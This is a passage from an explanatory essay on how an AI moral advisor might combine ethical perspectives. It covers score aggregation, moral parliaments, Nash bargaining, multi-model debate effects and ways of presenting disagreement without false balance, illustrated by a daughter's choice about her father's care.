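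- The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a share k of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. It resists any theory with a credence of k or less, but not one slightly above k.
- The highest median gives each option the score that has at most half the credence below it and at most half above. No theory with a low credence can dictate its result.

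With either replacement, the robot goes to the left room. The drawback of the median is that any theory with more than half the credence determines the choice alone, even if that choice is disastrous according to a theory with 49%. Szabo and colleagues accept that stakes should count to some extent, and suggest moderate trimming as the likely compromise.

The median can give a perverse result in the daughter's case. With the original scores it gives A 8, B 1 and C 7, and so recommends A. Multiplying the duty-based scores by ten, as before, raises the duty-based score for B from 1 to 10. That is higher than the consequentialist score of 9, so the median for B rises from 1 to 9 and the method now recommends B, the care home, even though the duty-based theory ranks it last. Szabo and colleagues would answer that their method assumes a common scale with a common zero, on which a score of 10 means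 that B is very good. A designer who gets the scores from a language model can't rely on that assumption.

Some fanaticism is also defensible. People insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen, and a 1% chance of doing something monstrous may deserve more than 1% of someone's attention. An advisor that leaves the decision to the user should run the calculation with and without the extreme theory. If the recommendation changes, the advisor should tell the user that it depends on a view she thinks is 99% likely to be false.

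### Counting one voice twice

Equal weights aren't neutral, because whoever draws up the list of voices determines how much each ethical perspective counts. With the three original voices, equal weights give C an average of 6.67, A 6.33 and B 3.33. Adding a second duty-based voice with the same scores as the first raises A's average to 7.00 and lowers C's to 6.50, so A wins, although the panel contains no new reason. Variance normalisation doesn't help, because it equalises the spread of each voice's scores without accounting for how many voices repeat each other.

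The standard reply is to assign credence to theories instead of voices. If the two duty-based voices split the one-third weight given to their theory, expected choiceworthiness returns to its original values and C wins. The same goes for Borda. This works well for exact copies, but most duplicates are partial. A Kantian and a follower of Ross agree about the promise but disagree about what could outweigh it, and nobody has a principled formula for how much weight they should share.

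Measuring how much ethical perspectives overlap can help a designer set their weights. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models judge thousands of everyday dilemmas from five ethical standpoints. The combined scores for justice and virtue had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for deontology and utilitarianism. An advisor with separate justice and virtue voices might therefore split one share of the weight between them. But a high correlation can also mean that two different theories happen to agree about most everyday cases, or that the models fail to distinguish them, so someone should read the reasons before merging any perspectives.

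### Attempts to build it

Takeshita and colleagues built an early working version of expected choiceworthiness with normalised scores. They trained three small language models on the ETHICS dataset, one each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and combined their outputs with equal weights. On short everyday statements, the combination matched ordinary people's moral judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the individual models.

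This is an odd measure of success, since the reason for using theories was that common sense may be wrong. The utilitarian model was also only loosely utilitarian, because the crowdworkers who produced its training data had rated the well-being of the one person in each sentence, not of everyone affected.

The team then asked three doctoral students in philosophy to compare the combined system with Delphi, a model trained directly on people's moral judgments. The students agreed with 14 of the combined system's 16 answers and 13 of Delphi's, a negligible difference. All three said that neither would help an expert think through a moral question, because neither gave reasons. Only one thought the combined system would help a non-expert more than Delphi. The test included no moral dilemmas, so it doesn't show how the method would handle the daughter's question.

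Yuan and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, and their method combines several models' judgments under each theory without weighing the theories against each other. They took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum, had GPT-4o-mini summarise them neutrally, and asked several models to rate how acceptable the conduct was under each theory, from 0 to 1. An algorithm then alternated between estimating the probability that each case was acceptable under each theory and re-estimating how reliably each model separated acceptable cases from unacceptable ones, giving more reliable models more influence. For example, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 on the cases that the models together rated acceptable and 0.42 on the others, so it counted for more than the older Llama 2 13B, which averaged 0.53 and 0.40.

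One test of the method added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain average, the fake model matched the group's verdict better than any real model did. The real models mostly gave cautious scores near the middle, so an extreme score could change the result. This is close to fanaticism, except that the extreme scores were random and reflected no moral view. The reliability weights kept the fake model's influence low.

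However, reliability here means agreement with the other models, so a persona that faithfully expresses an unpopular tradition would look unreliable. The method could help a designer combine several models' Confucian scores for option B. If it were used to combine scores from different traditions, it would tend to reduce the influence of whichever tradition disagreed most.

### Weights that change with the option

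A theory may be more trustworthy about some options than others. Nobody can predict how the daughter's father would settle into a care home, which makes the consequentialist's 9 for option B less certain than its 2 for option A, where she knows what life is like. Szabo and Modgil propose adjusting the credences to such circumstances, separately for each option:

c_x(t) = α × g(x, t) × c(t)

Here c(t) is the original credence in theory t, g(x, t) is a number greater than 0 and at most 1 for how well the theory handles option x in this situation, and α rescales the credences for each option so that they add up to 1. If g is 0.5 for the consequentialist theory on option B and 1 everywhere else, that theory's weight on B falls from 0.40 to 0.25, and B's expected choiceworthiness falls from 3.95 to 2.69.

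Szabo and Modgil proved that this kind of adjustment can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must do the same. Their proof covers expected choiceworthiness and any other rule whose rankings change in a certain way under suitable weights, provided the adjustment is flexible enough to produce those weights.

Their example again involves a firefighting robot, which can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. One utilitarian theory, with a credence of 0.6, scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. A second, with a credence of 0.4, uses moral rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. It scores the insulin at 4 and the patient at 3. The robot's computer is too slow to predict consequences well, so g is 0.1 for every score except the second theory's score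 for the patient, which comes from a simple rule. For the insulin, the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a total of 2.2. For the patient, the weights become about 0.13 and 0.87, which gives 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, even though both theories score the insulin higher.

Szabo and Modgil don't regard this as a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women were admitted at a higher rate than men within departments but at a lower rate overall, because more of them had applied to departments that rejected most applicants. On this view, the surprising result shows the limits of methods that ignore context.

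The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify following it. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory still prefers the insulin by the same margin, but the totals are now 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, and the violation disappears. The patient won only because the second theory's scores are generally higher and the adjustment gave them more weight for that option. With fixed credences, subtracting a constant from one theory's scores cannot change the ranking.

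If a prediction is doubtful, a designer can correct the prediction itself. Uncertainty about how the father would settle in a care home should lower the consequentialist's score for B or widen its range. It should also inform the scores from the other perspectives, since whether he would be miserable matters to them too. It gives the daughter no reason to find consequentialism less plausible. MacAskill and colleagues see something wrong with choosing an option that every theory forbids when all of them permit another. An advisor that varies its weights should therefore first remove any option that every perspective ranks below some alternative, such as selling the house without telling her father when she could tell him first.

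## Letting the perspectives bargain and vote: the moral parliament

Adding up scores from different ethical theories requires a common scale, and there is no agreed way to build one. A moral parliament is meant to work without one. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to how likely the user thinks that theory is to be right. The delegates bargain and vote, and the user does what the assembly decides.

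With the daughter's credences, 40 of the 100 delegates are consequentialist, 35 duty-based and 25 Confucian. Their scores are the same as before. The consequentialists give 2 to A (care by the daughter), 9 to B (the care home) and 7 to C (the live-in carer). The duty-based delegates give A, B and C 9, 1 and 6, and the Confucians give them 8, 0 and 7.

### From a metaphor to a procedure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) described the idea, which he developed with his colleague Toby Ord, in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*. He called the parliament a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly correct. In his example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism. The few utilitarian delegates give up their influence on most issues in return for getting their way on the one they care about most. The person therefore lives selfishly but donates part of their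 income to research on risks to humanity's survival.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the metaphor into something closer to a procedure. They wanted to prevent a majority from ignoring everyone else, as it can in ordinary voting. If the daughter's delegates vote for their favourites, A wins by 60 to 40, because the duty-based and Confucian delegates both rank it first. Those 60 have no reason to negotiate, and the consequentialists' very low score for A has no effect.

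Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional-chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If each delegate votes for its favourite, the result is a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. The consequentialists can expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 from this lottery. The table compares the lottery with choosing C for certain.

| Delegates | Number | Lottery between favourites | C for certain |
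|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 40 | 4.8 | 7 |
| Duty-based | 35 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Confucian | 25 | 4.8 | 7 |

All three groups do better with C, so they agree to vote for it.

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate rejects. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom's post had already proposed this. In this example, all 100 delegates vote for C, so C wins.

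The compromise depends on the delegates not knowing the real rule. If they knew it, the 60 delegates who prefer A would vote for A, which is worth 9 and 8 to them, instead of C, which is worth 6 and 7. Newberry and Ord point out that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know. This is harder to arrange when a language model plays a delegate, because the paper may be in the model's training data.

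The agreement also has to be binding. A duty-based delegate who breaks it and votes for A gives A an extra 1% chance of winning at C's expense, and gains 0.03 in expected score whatever the others do. If every delegate reasoned this way, they would end up with the lottery again. An advisor that uses this method therefore has to record the deal and cast the votes itself.

C wins narrowly, because the duty-based delegates gain only 0.2 from it. If the daughter's credence in consequentialism were 35% instead of 40%, the lottery would be worth 6.2 to them and they would reject C. They might still accept an improved version, such as one where the daughter looks after her father herself on certain days.

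### Advantages over adding up scores

The delegates never compare their scores with another theory's. If we multiply the duty-based scores by ten, the lottery is worth 58 to the duty-based delegates and C is worth 60, so they still agree to C. Under expected choiceworthiness, the same change moved the recommendation from C to A. Assigning enormous stakes to a choice also doesn't give a theory more delegates, which gives the parliament some protection against fanaticism.

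Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose someone gives two moral theories equal credence. The first theory scores option A at 10 and option B at 1, the second reverses those scores, and both score option C at 5. The expected scores are then 5.5 for A, 5.5 for B and 5 for C. Changing the credences or rescaling either theory's scores would never put C first, although many people would prefer it because it isn't appalling under either theory.

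Newberry and Ord claim this advantage only for some versions of the parliament, and their preferred version doesn't seem to be one of them. A 50:50 lottery between the first two options gives each side an expected score of 5.5, so delegates who care only about their expected score would reject a guaranteed 5. Delegates would accept it only if they disliked gambling, and Newberry and Ord don't specify how delegates should feel about risk.

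### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the vote and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, adapted so that more probable theories have more influence. The rule is to choose the option a with the highest value of

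N(a) = Π (CW_i(a) − d_i)^c_i

where Π means that we multiply the terms for all the theories together. The scores CW_i(a) and credences c_i are the same as before. The new term, d_i, is the score that theory i gets if the talks fail. Together, these scores form the disagreement point. No theory has to accept less than its own d_i.

If the talks fail and a lottery between the groups' favourite options follows, the disagreement point is 4.8, 5.8 and 4.8. C has a Nash product of 2.2^0.40 × 0.2^0.35 × 2.2^0.25, or about 0.95. A leaves the consequentialists below their fallback score of 4.8, and B leaves the other two groups below theirs, so C is the only option of the three that every group can accept. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten would multiply every product by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

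In a wage negotiation, the disagreement point might be a strike. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so the designer has to choose a disagreement point. In the daughter's case, that choice can lead to any of the three options.

| If the delegates fail to agree | Consequentialist | Duty-based | Confucian | Result |
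|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery between their favourites decides | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 | C |
| Each theory gets its lowest score | 2 | 1 | 0 | C |
| The daughter carries on as now (A) | 2 | 9 | 8 | A |
| The most probable theory decides (B) | 9 | 1 | 0 | B |

The third row is probably the most realistic, since a carer who puts off the decision keeps providing care. But when continued care is the fallback, the duty-based and Confucian delegates already have their favourite option and will reject any change. Her exhaustion, which is the reason she asked for advice, then has no effect unless it has already changed their scores. The fourth row gives the consequentialists the same power to refuse.

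Some disagreement points also depend on which options are listed. Suppose we add the unproven treatment abroad, which the consequentialists score at −20 and the other delegates at 5. It scores below C under every theory. But in the second row of the table, adding it lowers the consequentialists' lowest score from 2 to −20, which weakens their bargaining position so much that A wins instead of C. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by taking the lowest scores only from options that no alternative beats under every theory. The same restriction can fix variance normalisation, which this option disrupted earlier.

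The full Nash method can also recommend a lottery. With the fallback in the first row, the best result is an 82% chance of C and an 18% chance of A, which gives the duty-based delegates a larger share of the gains. No sensible advisor would tell the daughter to draw lots for her father's future, and a mixed arrangement would make more sense, such as a live-in carer for most of the week and the daughter for a little over one day.

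The method rates a gamble and a mixed arrangement equally if they have the same expected scores, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a flaw. In their example, someone is torn between giving to charities for people and charities for animals. Many people in this position would like to split the money, but few would be just as happy to flip a coin and give it all to one cause. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

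### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released an interactive moral parliament in 2024 to help donors divide money between charities. Users choose which worldviews to include and how many delegates each one gets. They then choose from 19 hypothetical projects, and can change how much good each would do if it succeeded and how likely it is to fail or backfire. They also select a decision rule, such as following the favourite theory, maximising expected choiceworthiness, approval voting or Nash bargaining.

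The tool represents a worldview as a set of numbers from 0 to 1. The numbers show how much weight it gives to:

- different kinds of creature;
- present and future individuals;
- creating good things and preventing bad ones;
- pleasure, flourishing and justice;
- avoiding risk.

Users can edit these numbers. The default Kantian settings give full weight to humans and none to other animals, and count justice but not pleasure or pain. Rethink Priorities admit that deontologists may not fit this format, since they may care more about what is permissible than about how much value an action produces.

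In one test, Rethink Priorities based a parliament on a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. They had nine projects to choose from. Under expected choiceworthiness, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI projects. Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the least popular option in each round, favoured shrimp welfare. Under approval voting and Nash bargaining, the money was spread more widely. The delegates' worldviews were the same each time, so the decision rule caused the differences.

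Rethink Priorities' supplement, *Metanormative Methods*, explains the bargaining rule. If the delegates can't agree, each worldview spends its own share of the budget as it likes. Two worldviews with different first choices may pool their money on a shared second choice, but only if it is more than half as good as their first choices. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) also has theories bargain over shares of a person's resources. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* starts from the common intuition that donors should split their donations in proportion to their credences.

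This works better for charitable budgets than for the daughter's decision, because she can divide her time but can't partly sell the house or partly keep her promise. Rethink Priorities also offers a bioethics version of the tool, but it deals with hypothetical public health projects. None of the standard categories covers a promise or a child's duty to a parent, so a designer would have to add them.

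### Objections and replies

Whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power. If the delegates could choose only between A and B, they would have nothing to trade, and A would win 60 to 40. Newberry and Ord partly solve this problem by letting delegates propose new options while they negotiate. In the daughter's parliament, for example, a consequentialist delegate could propose a temporary night carer.

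The designer also has to decide how many choices to include in one decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who can kill one person or let two die, and can also give $1 million either to homeless people or to projects that reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally unsure between a utilitarian theory, which gives most weight to the donation, and common-sense morality, which gives most weight to the killing. If she decides the two questions separately, the Nash bargaining solution is to flip a coin for each. If she decides them together, the solution follows each theory on the question to which it gives most weight, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This outcome scores 9 under both theories, on a scale where each theory's best outcome scores 10.

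The daughter could treat the house and her father's care as one question or two. Deciding both together allows more deals, but Newberry and Ord warn that combining every choice in a person's life would be impossible in practice. They also concede that separate votes can lead to a series of choices that is worse by every theory's standards. Gustafsson found the same problem with following a favourite theory. Pairwise votes can also be circular. If three equally probable theories rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two-thirds of the votes. The daughter's scores avoid this problem because A beats both of the other options by 60 to 40.

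Delegates might also make threats, even ones that their own moral theory would probably condemn. Suppose the treatment abroad is on the agenda, and the duty-based delegates say they will vote for it unless everyone accepts A. If they carried out this threat, the consequentialists' expected score would fall to −2.9, so the consequentialists would do better to accept A, which is worth 2 to them. Carrying out the threat would also hurt the duty-based delegates, who would get 4.4 instead of 5.8, but they wouldn't have to do so if the threat worked.

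Rethink Priorities leave open how to prevent extortion. They also discuss the worry that delegates might hide their real preferences, and quote William MacAskill's reply that theories are not agents and so can't deceive anyone. That is a good answer when a person works through the method on paper, but a language model can misstate a theory's preferences by accident. A designer can stop threats by requiring every delegate to vote for its real favourite unless it has made a deal, because the outcome without a deal is then the same whatever a delegate threatens to do.

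How someone divides ethical views into theories matters less in a moral parliament than when they follow their favourite theory. Ninety utilitarian delegates have the same number of votes whether they form one party or ten. Splitting a theory doesn't change the Nash product either, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). But if every persona gets one vote, as in Zohny's ADEPT, splitting a theory into more personas gives it more votes.

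A parliament can also choose an option that no theory recommends. None of the three perspectives ranks C first, so if the daughter asks why she should hire a live-in carer, the advisor can't point to a theory on which it is the best choice. Approval voting can make this problem worse. Rethink Priorities give an example in which an option that half the voters find merely acceptable beats one that 45% think is by far the best.

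A defender of the parliament can reply that the daughter doesn't know which theory is correct, so she can reasonably choose an option that isn't terrible according to any of them. This is fair, as long as the advisor tells her that C is a compromise. But some theories don't allow every kind of compromise. A strict Kantian could accept C because it keeps the promise, but couldn't accept two days a week in a care home in exchange for winning some other vote.

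### Parliaments of language models

The delegates in these examples follow fixed scores, but several developers have tried using language models as delegates instead. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an Automated Moral Parliament in which models representing deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics debate possible answers and then vote. The models vote as if each answer's chance of winning were proportional to its share of the votes.

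When delegates bargain, the Confucian delegate can vote for C while still holding that A is better, but when they debate, it may abandon that view. The daughter then loses the perspective to which she gave 25% of her credence. If the advisor reports only the final vote, she can't tell whether the delegate made a deal or gave up its position.

Deliberation may also shift the models' judgments in a particular direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical models moved towards utilitarian judgments when they deliberated together. If this happened in the daughter's parliament, the consequentialist view could gain more influence than her credences justify.

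The order in which models speak can matter too, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) showed on a large scale in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. They took the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, choosing from five verdicts: the poster, the other side, both, neither, or not enough information.

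Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared two sets of debate rules. In parallel debates, the models answered at the same time and saw each other's answers only between rounds. In sequential debates, they took turns, and each could see the answers already given in that round. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The main experiments covered 15,000 debates, and another 15,000 used open models.

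In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. But in sequential debates, GPT-4.1 often adopted the verdict of the model that answered before it. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round in 66% of their parallel debates. In their sequential debates, nearly 90% ended in the first round when Claude answered first, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first.

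The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate a model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow other models. The second column of the table shows how much the odds of a model giving a verdict rose if it had given that verdict in the previous round. The third shows how much they rose for each other model that had already given that verdict in the same round.

| Model | Effect of its own previous verdict | Effect of each earlier speaker |
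|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 times | 9.20 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 times | 1.03 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 times | 5.21 times |

When all three models took turns, they agreed on almost every post, but their verdict could still depend on who spoke when. With GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, more than 70% of the debates ended with the poster cleared of blame. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Telling the models to value consensus as much as correctness made them change their verdicts more often in parallel debates, but they didn't agree more often.

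Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, and newer models that reason before answering may behave differently. The models they tested also had no ethical theories to represent and no deals to make. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the open models, showed no tendency to follow earlier speakers, so designers need to test the model they plan to use. Still, if six personas run on a model that follows others as readily as GPT-4.1 did, the first persona to speak could have far more influence than its share of the credence justifies. A duplicate persona could also sway the others before anyone votes, even if the advisor gives it no extra delegates.

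The safest approach is to have each persona score the options privately, fix those scores, and let ordinary software work out the deals and count the votes. The personas can still debate beforehand to catch factual mistakes or suggest a missing option, but a persona that changes its scores afterwards should have to name the fact that changed them. The designer should also run the debate several times in different orders and use more than one fallback. If the result changes, the advisor shouldn't announce that "the parliament" chose C. It could instead tell the daughter: "All three perspectives can accept a live-in carer, but none ranks it first. They agree on it only if the alternative is a gamble between caring for him yourself and a care home. If the alternative is carrying on as you are, two of the three prefer that."

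## Presenting disagreement without false balance

When its perspectives disagree, an advisor has to decide how many words to give each view, which to present first and how to describe each one. Journalists have often treated every view alike, and this has sometimes misled their readers, so the approach may be less safe for an advisor than it looks.

### Equal treatment in the news

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news writing, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible or significant when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one side. One of its examples is a commentator who accepts that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii, then adds that it is fine for others to keep questioning it. Reporters usually mean well, since they want readers to form their own opinions, but they go wrong when they treat facts that anyone can check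 as matters of opinion.

An AI moral advisor that presents a false claim alongside a rebuttal may still mislead its users. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites 2020 research by Barrera and colleagues as evidence that a false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check comes with it. It also cites Sarah Stein Lubrano, who rejects the common assumption that the truth will emerge if two sides simply debate each other.

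### A chatbot that gave climate denial half the headlines

Shreya Dubey and four colleagues built a news chatbot, Infobot, that presented climate change in this way. Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, summarises their paper, *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots among individuals with varying conspiracy beliefs*. Infobot offered eight headlines. Four took the mainstream scientific position, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. Users clicked on headlines to read summaries and had to read at least four.

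The first study had 177 American participants, 84 with strong beliefs in conspiracy theories generally and 93 with weak ones. The strong believers trusted the bot more, liked it more and were more eager to use such a tool again. Both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and contrarian articles, but the strong believers spent less time reading the mainstream ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they thought humans were warming the planet, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people, sorted by belief in climate conspiracies. The climate conspiracy believers also trusted the bot more.

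Every participant used the same balanced bot, so the study can't show that balance caused their trust. A bot with seven mainstream headlines and one contrarian one might have been trusted as much. The researchers also left out people with moderate beliefs, and each participant used the bot only once. Still, the people most likely to be wrong about the climate trusted it most, which makes users' trust a poor test of whether an answer is properly balanced. Dubey warns that her bot's format risks giving misleading views the same weight as the scientific consensus.

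### Separating facts from values

There is no scientific consensus on which of the three kinds of care the daughter should choose. Asking whether people would still disagree if they all accepted the same facts helps show how far the idea of false balance applies to her choice.

Suppose she also asks whether her father should have a flu jab, because her brother says the jab gives people flu. Injected flu vaccines contain no live virus and can't cause flu. If her brother accepted that, his objection would disappear. Evidence can settle that dispute but not the one about how much the promise matters, because she and her brother could still disagree about that even if they agreed about the risk of another fall, the price of the house and how their father would feel in a care home.

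Many sentences combine factual and moral claims. "He would be better off in a care home" combines predictions about falls and loneliness with a judgment about which matters more. The designer should apply the test to each claim, not to the question as a whole. The advisor can state settled facts once, before presenting any perspective. For unsettled facts, such as how this man would adapt to a care home, it should say how uncertain the prediction is. It shouldn't assign the optimistic estimate to one perspective and the pessimistic one to another, as if they were moral positions.

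Facts can't always be separated cleanly from values. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the two are deeply entangled, partly because people's values affect which sources they believe. The brother, for instance, may distrust health authorities. The advisor then has a reason to explain how researchers know what is in the vaccine, but the vaccine's contents are still a matter of fact.

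False balance can still arise in a dispute about values. An advisor can create it by including an argument that rests on a factual error, or by presenting a view that almost nobody holds as a common one. It can also invent a dispute, for example over whether a daughter may sell the house behind her father's back, which every perspective rejects. But nobody can calculate how much space a consideration such as a promise deserves in the answer.

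An insistent user might also push a model into false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three language models with users who voiced scepticism about science, and none retreated into false balance. Instead, Llama's use of phrases asserting a scientific consensus roughly tripled. This is better than giving in, but the brother may need an explanation more than another reminder that experts agree.

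### Four rules for allotting space

Suppose the advisor has 300 words for each question. In the earlier invented survey about the father's care, 45% of adults favour the care home (B), 35% the live-in carer (C) and 20% care by the daughter (A). Suppose also that 30% of the public and 1% of doctors think the flu jab can cause flu.

| Rule | Where should he live? | Can the jab give him flu? |
|---|---|---|
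| Equal space | 100 words for each option | 150 words for the false answer |
| Public support | 135 words for B, 105 for C, 60 for A | 90 words for the false answer |
| Expert support | Depends on which experts | 3 words for the false answer |
| Strength of argument | Depends on who judges | A correction only |

Equal space misleads on the flu jab but suits the father's care fairly well, because it doesn't imply a measurement that nobody can make. Duplicate options distort equal space just as they distort equal weights. If the advisor lists two care homes separately, care homes get half the answer.

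If an advisor gives each view space in proportion to its public support, the daughter learns what other people would do, which isn't what she asked. A false claim also gets more space as more people come to believe it.

Expert support is a good guide for the flu jab. For the father's care, a geriatrician knows about falls and a lawyer knows about the house, but neither has special knowledge of how much a promise should count. Moral philosophers might, but they split almost evenly in the 2020 survey, so their support gives little guidance.

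For factual claims, allotting space by strength of argument amounts to following the evidence. But a Kantian and a consequentialist will rate the same argument about the promise very differently. If the model rated the arguments itself, it would be giving the daughter a verdict through the space each argument got, without telling her it was doing so.

A designer can therefore let evidence decide how much space factual claims get, and start with equal space for each side when values conflict. A perspective that needs less explanation should get less space, since padding it wastes the reader's time. On the flu jab, the advisor might answer: "The jab can't give him flu, because it contains no live virus. Some people feel feverish for a day or two afterwards, which may be why your brother thinks it causes flu. Whether your father wants the jab is a separate question, and you should ask him."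 This answer acknowledges why the brother may believe his claim without suggesting that it could be true.

### Order, length, tone and labels

Two views given the same number of words can still be treated unequally, because a reader may take the first as the normal choice or the last as the conclusion. Varying the order between users evens this out across thousands of people, but the daughter sees only one order. The advisor could present the options in the order she listed them and tell her it is doing so.

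An answer can give both sides the same amount of space and still mislead. If it makes the case for the care home in one developed argument and the case for the live-in carer in five short bullet points, the care home will probably look like the better thought-out choice.

People notice the tone of an answer. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues thought an answer about birthright citizenship was biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Others found cost-benefit analysis of moral problems dehumanising. A moral advisor that introduces every option with a list of costs and benefits has already adopted a consequentialist way of thinking before it presents the Kantian or Confucian perspective.

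Wording can also favor one side. "Putting him in a home" and "moving him somewhere with staff at night" describe the same act, but the first sounds harsher. Calling the Confucian view "traditional" and the consequentialist view "practical" suggests that only the second is useful in practice. Writing that one side "claims" something while the other "points out" something suggests that only the second is right.

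### Maximum equal approval

A designer could let the people who disagree decide whether an answer is fair. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view among others. Under this proposal, the best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors look for a text that all the main parties to a dispute accept as an accurate account of their views.

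Stray and colleagues later gave the idea a formal definition. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the approval that answer y gets from each side. First discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. Then choose

y* = the answer in P with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

Suppose the people surveyed about the daughter's question are split between those who think her father should stay at home (A or C) and those who favour the care home (B). All the percentages are invented.

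| Draft answer | Home side approves | Care-home side approves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Argues for keeping him at home | 82% | 31% | 51 |
| 2. Argues for the care home | 28% | 84% | 56 |
| 3. "Every family is different" | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| 4. The best case for each side | 68% | 67% | 1 |

Draft 3 has the smallest gap, but both sides approve of draft 4 more than draft 3, so draft 3 is eliminated at the first step. Draft 4 has the smallest gap of the three remaining drafts, so it wins.

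Stray and colleagues tested the method on 20 American political issues, such as abortion and gun control, using ten questions on each from Reddit. Five leading models answered every question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer that had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The 7,434 participants each rated four answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows average approval of the GPT-5.4 answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

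| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer met the standard of maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer met it on more than 15%. On average, each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued its own case, but the difference varied sharply. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side. One participant dismissed a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

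The main weakness is that people can approve of answers that aren't true. Stray and colleagues expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they left this for future research. The Infobot study gives some reason for doubt, since even users with weak conspiracy beliefs generally responded well to a bot that listed hoax claims beside climate science. Stray would also have an advisor give a flat-earther the best arguments for a flat earth, in the hope that the user will find the better arguments more convincing. Lubrano rejects the assumption that better arguments win people over.

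With this method, someone also has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule for an answer with room for k sides, which guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population. The 20% who think the daughter should keep caring for her father herself would be guaranteed a place in an answer with five sides, but not in one with three. The father's own view has no guarantee in either case, because he is one person.

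Insisting on a small gap can also sacrifice a lot of approval. Suppose a fifth draft won approval from 90% of the home side and 66% of the care-home side. It would stay on the frontier, but draft 4 would still win because its gap is smaller. Choosing draft 4 over the fifth draft would lower the home side's approval by 22 percentage points and raise the care-home side's by only one.

The wording of the survey also matters. Stray wanted to ask whether an answer fairly includes a person's view, but the main results of the 2026 study come from the statement "I approve of this AI response". When participants rated whether the answer was fair, the balanced version scored at most 2% lower on average. Balanced answers may therefore get less approval partly because people like hearing their own side.

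Finally, Stray designed the method to keep the public's trust in a shared source of information, but the daughter needs help with a decision. Both sides could approve of an answer that never mentions a night carer. Maximum equal approval is a good test of whether an advisor describes each view fairly, but it can't show whether the answer is useful to her.

### What developers exempt from balance

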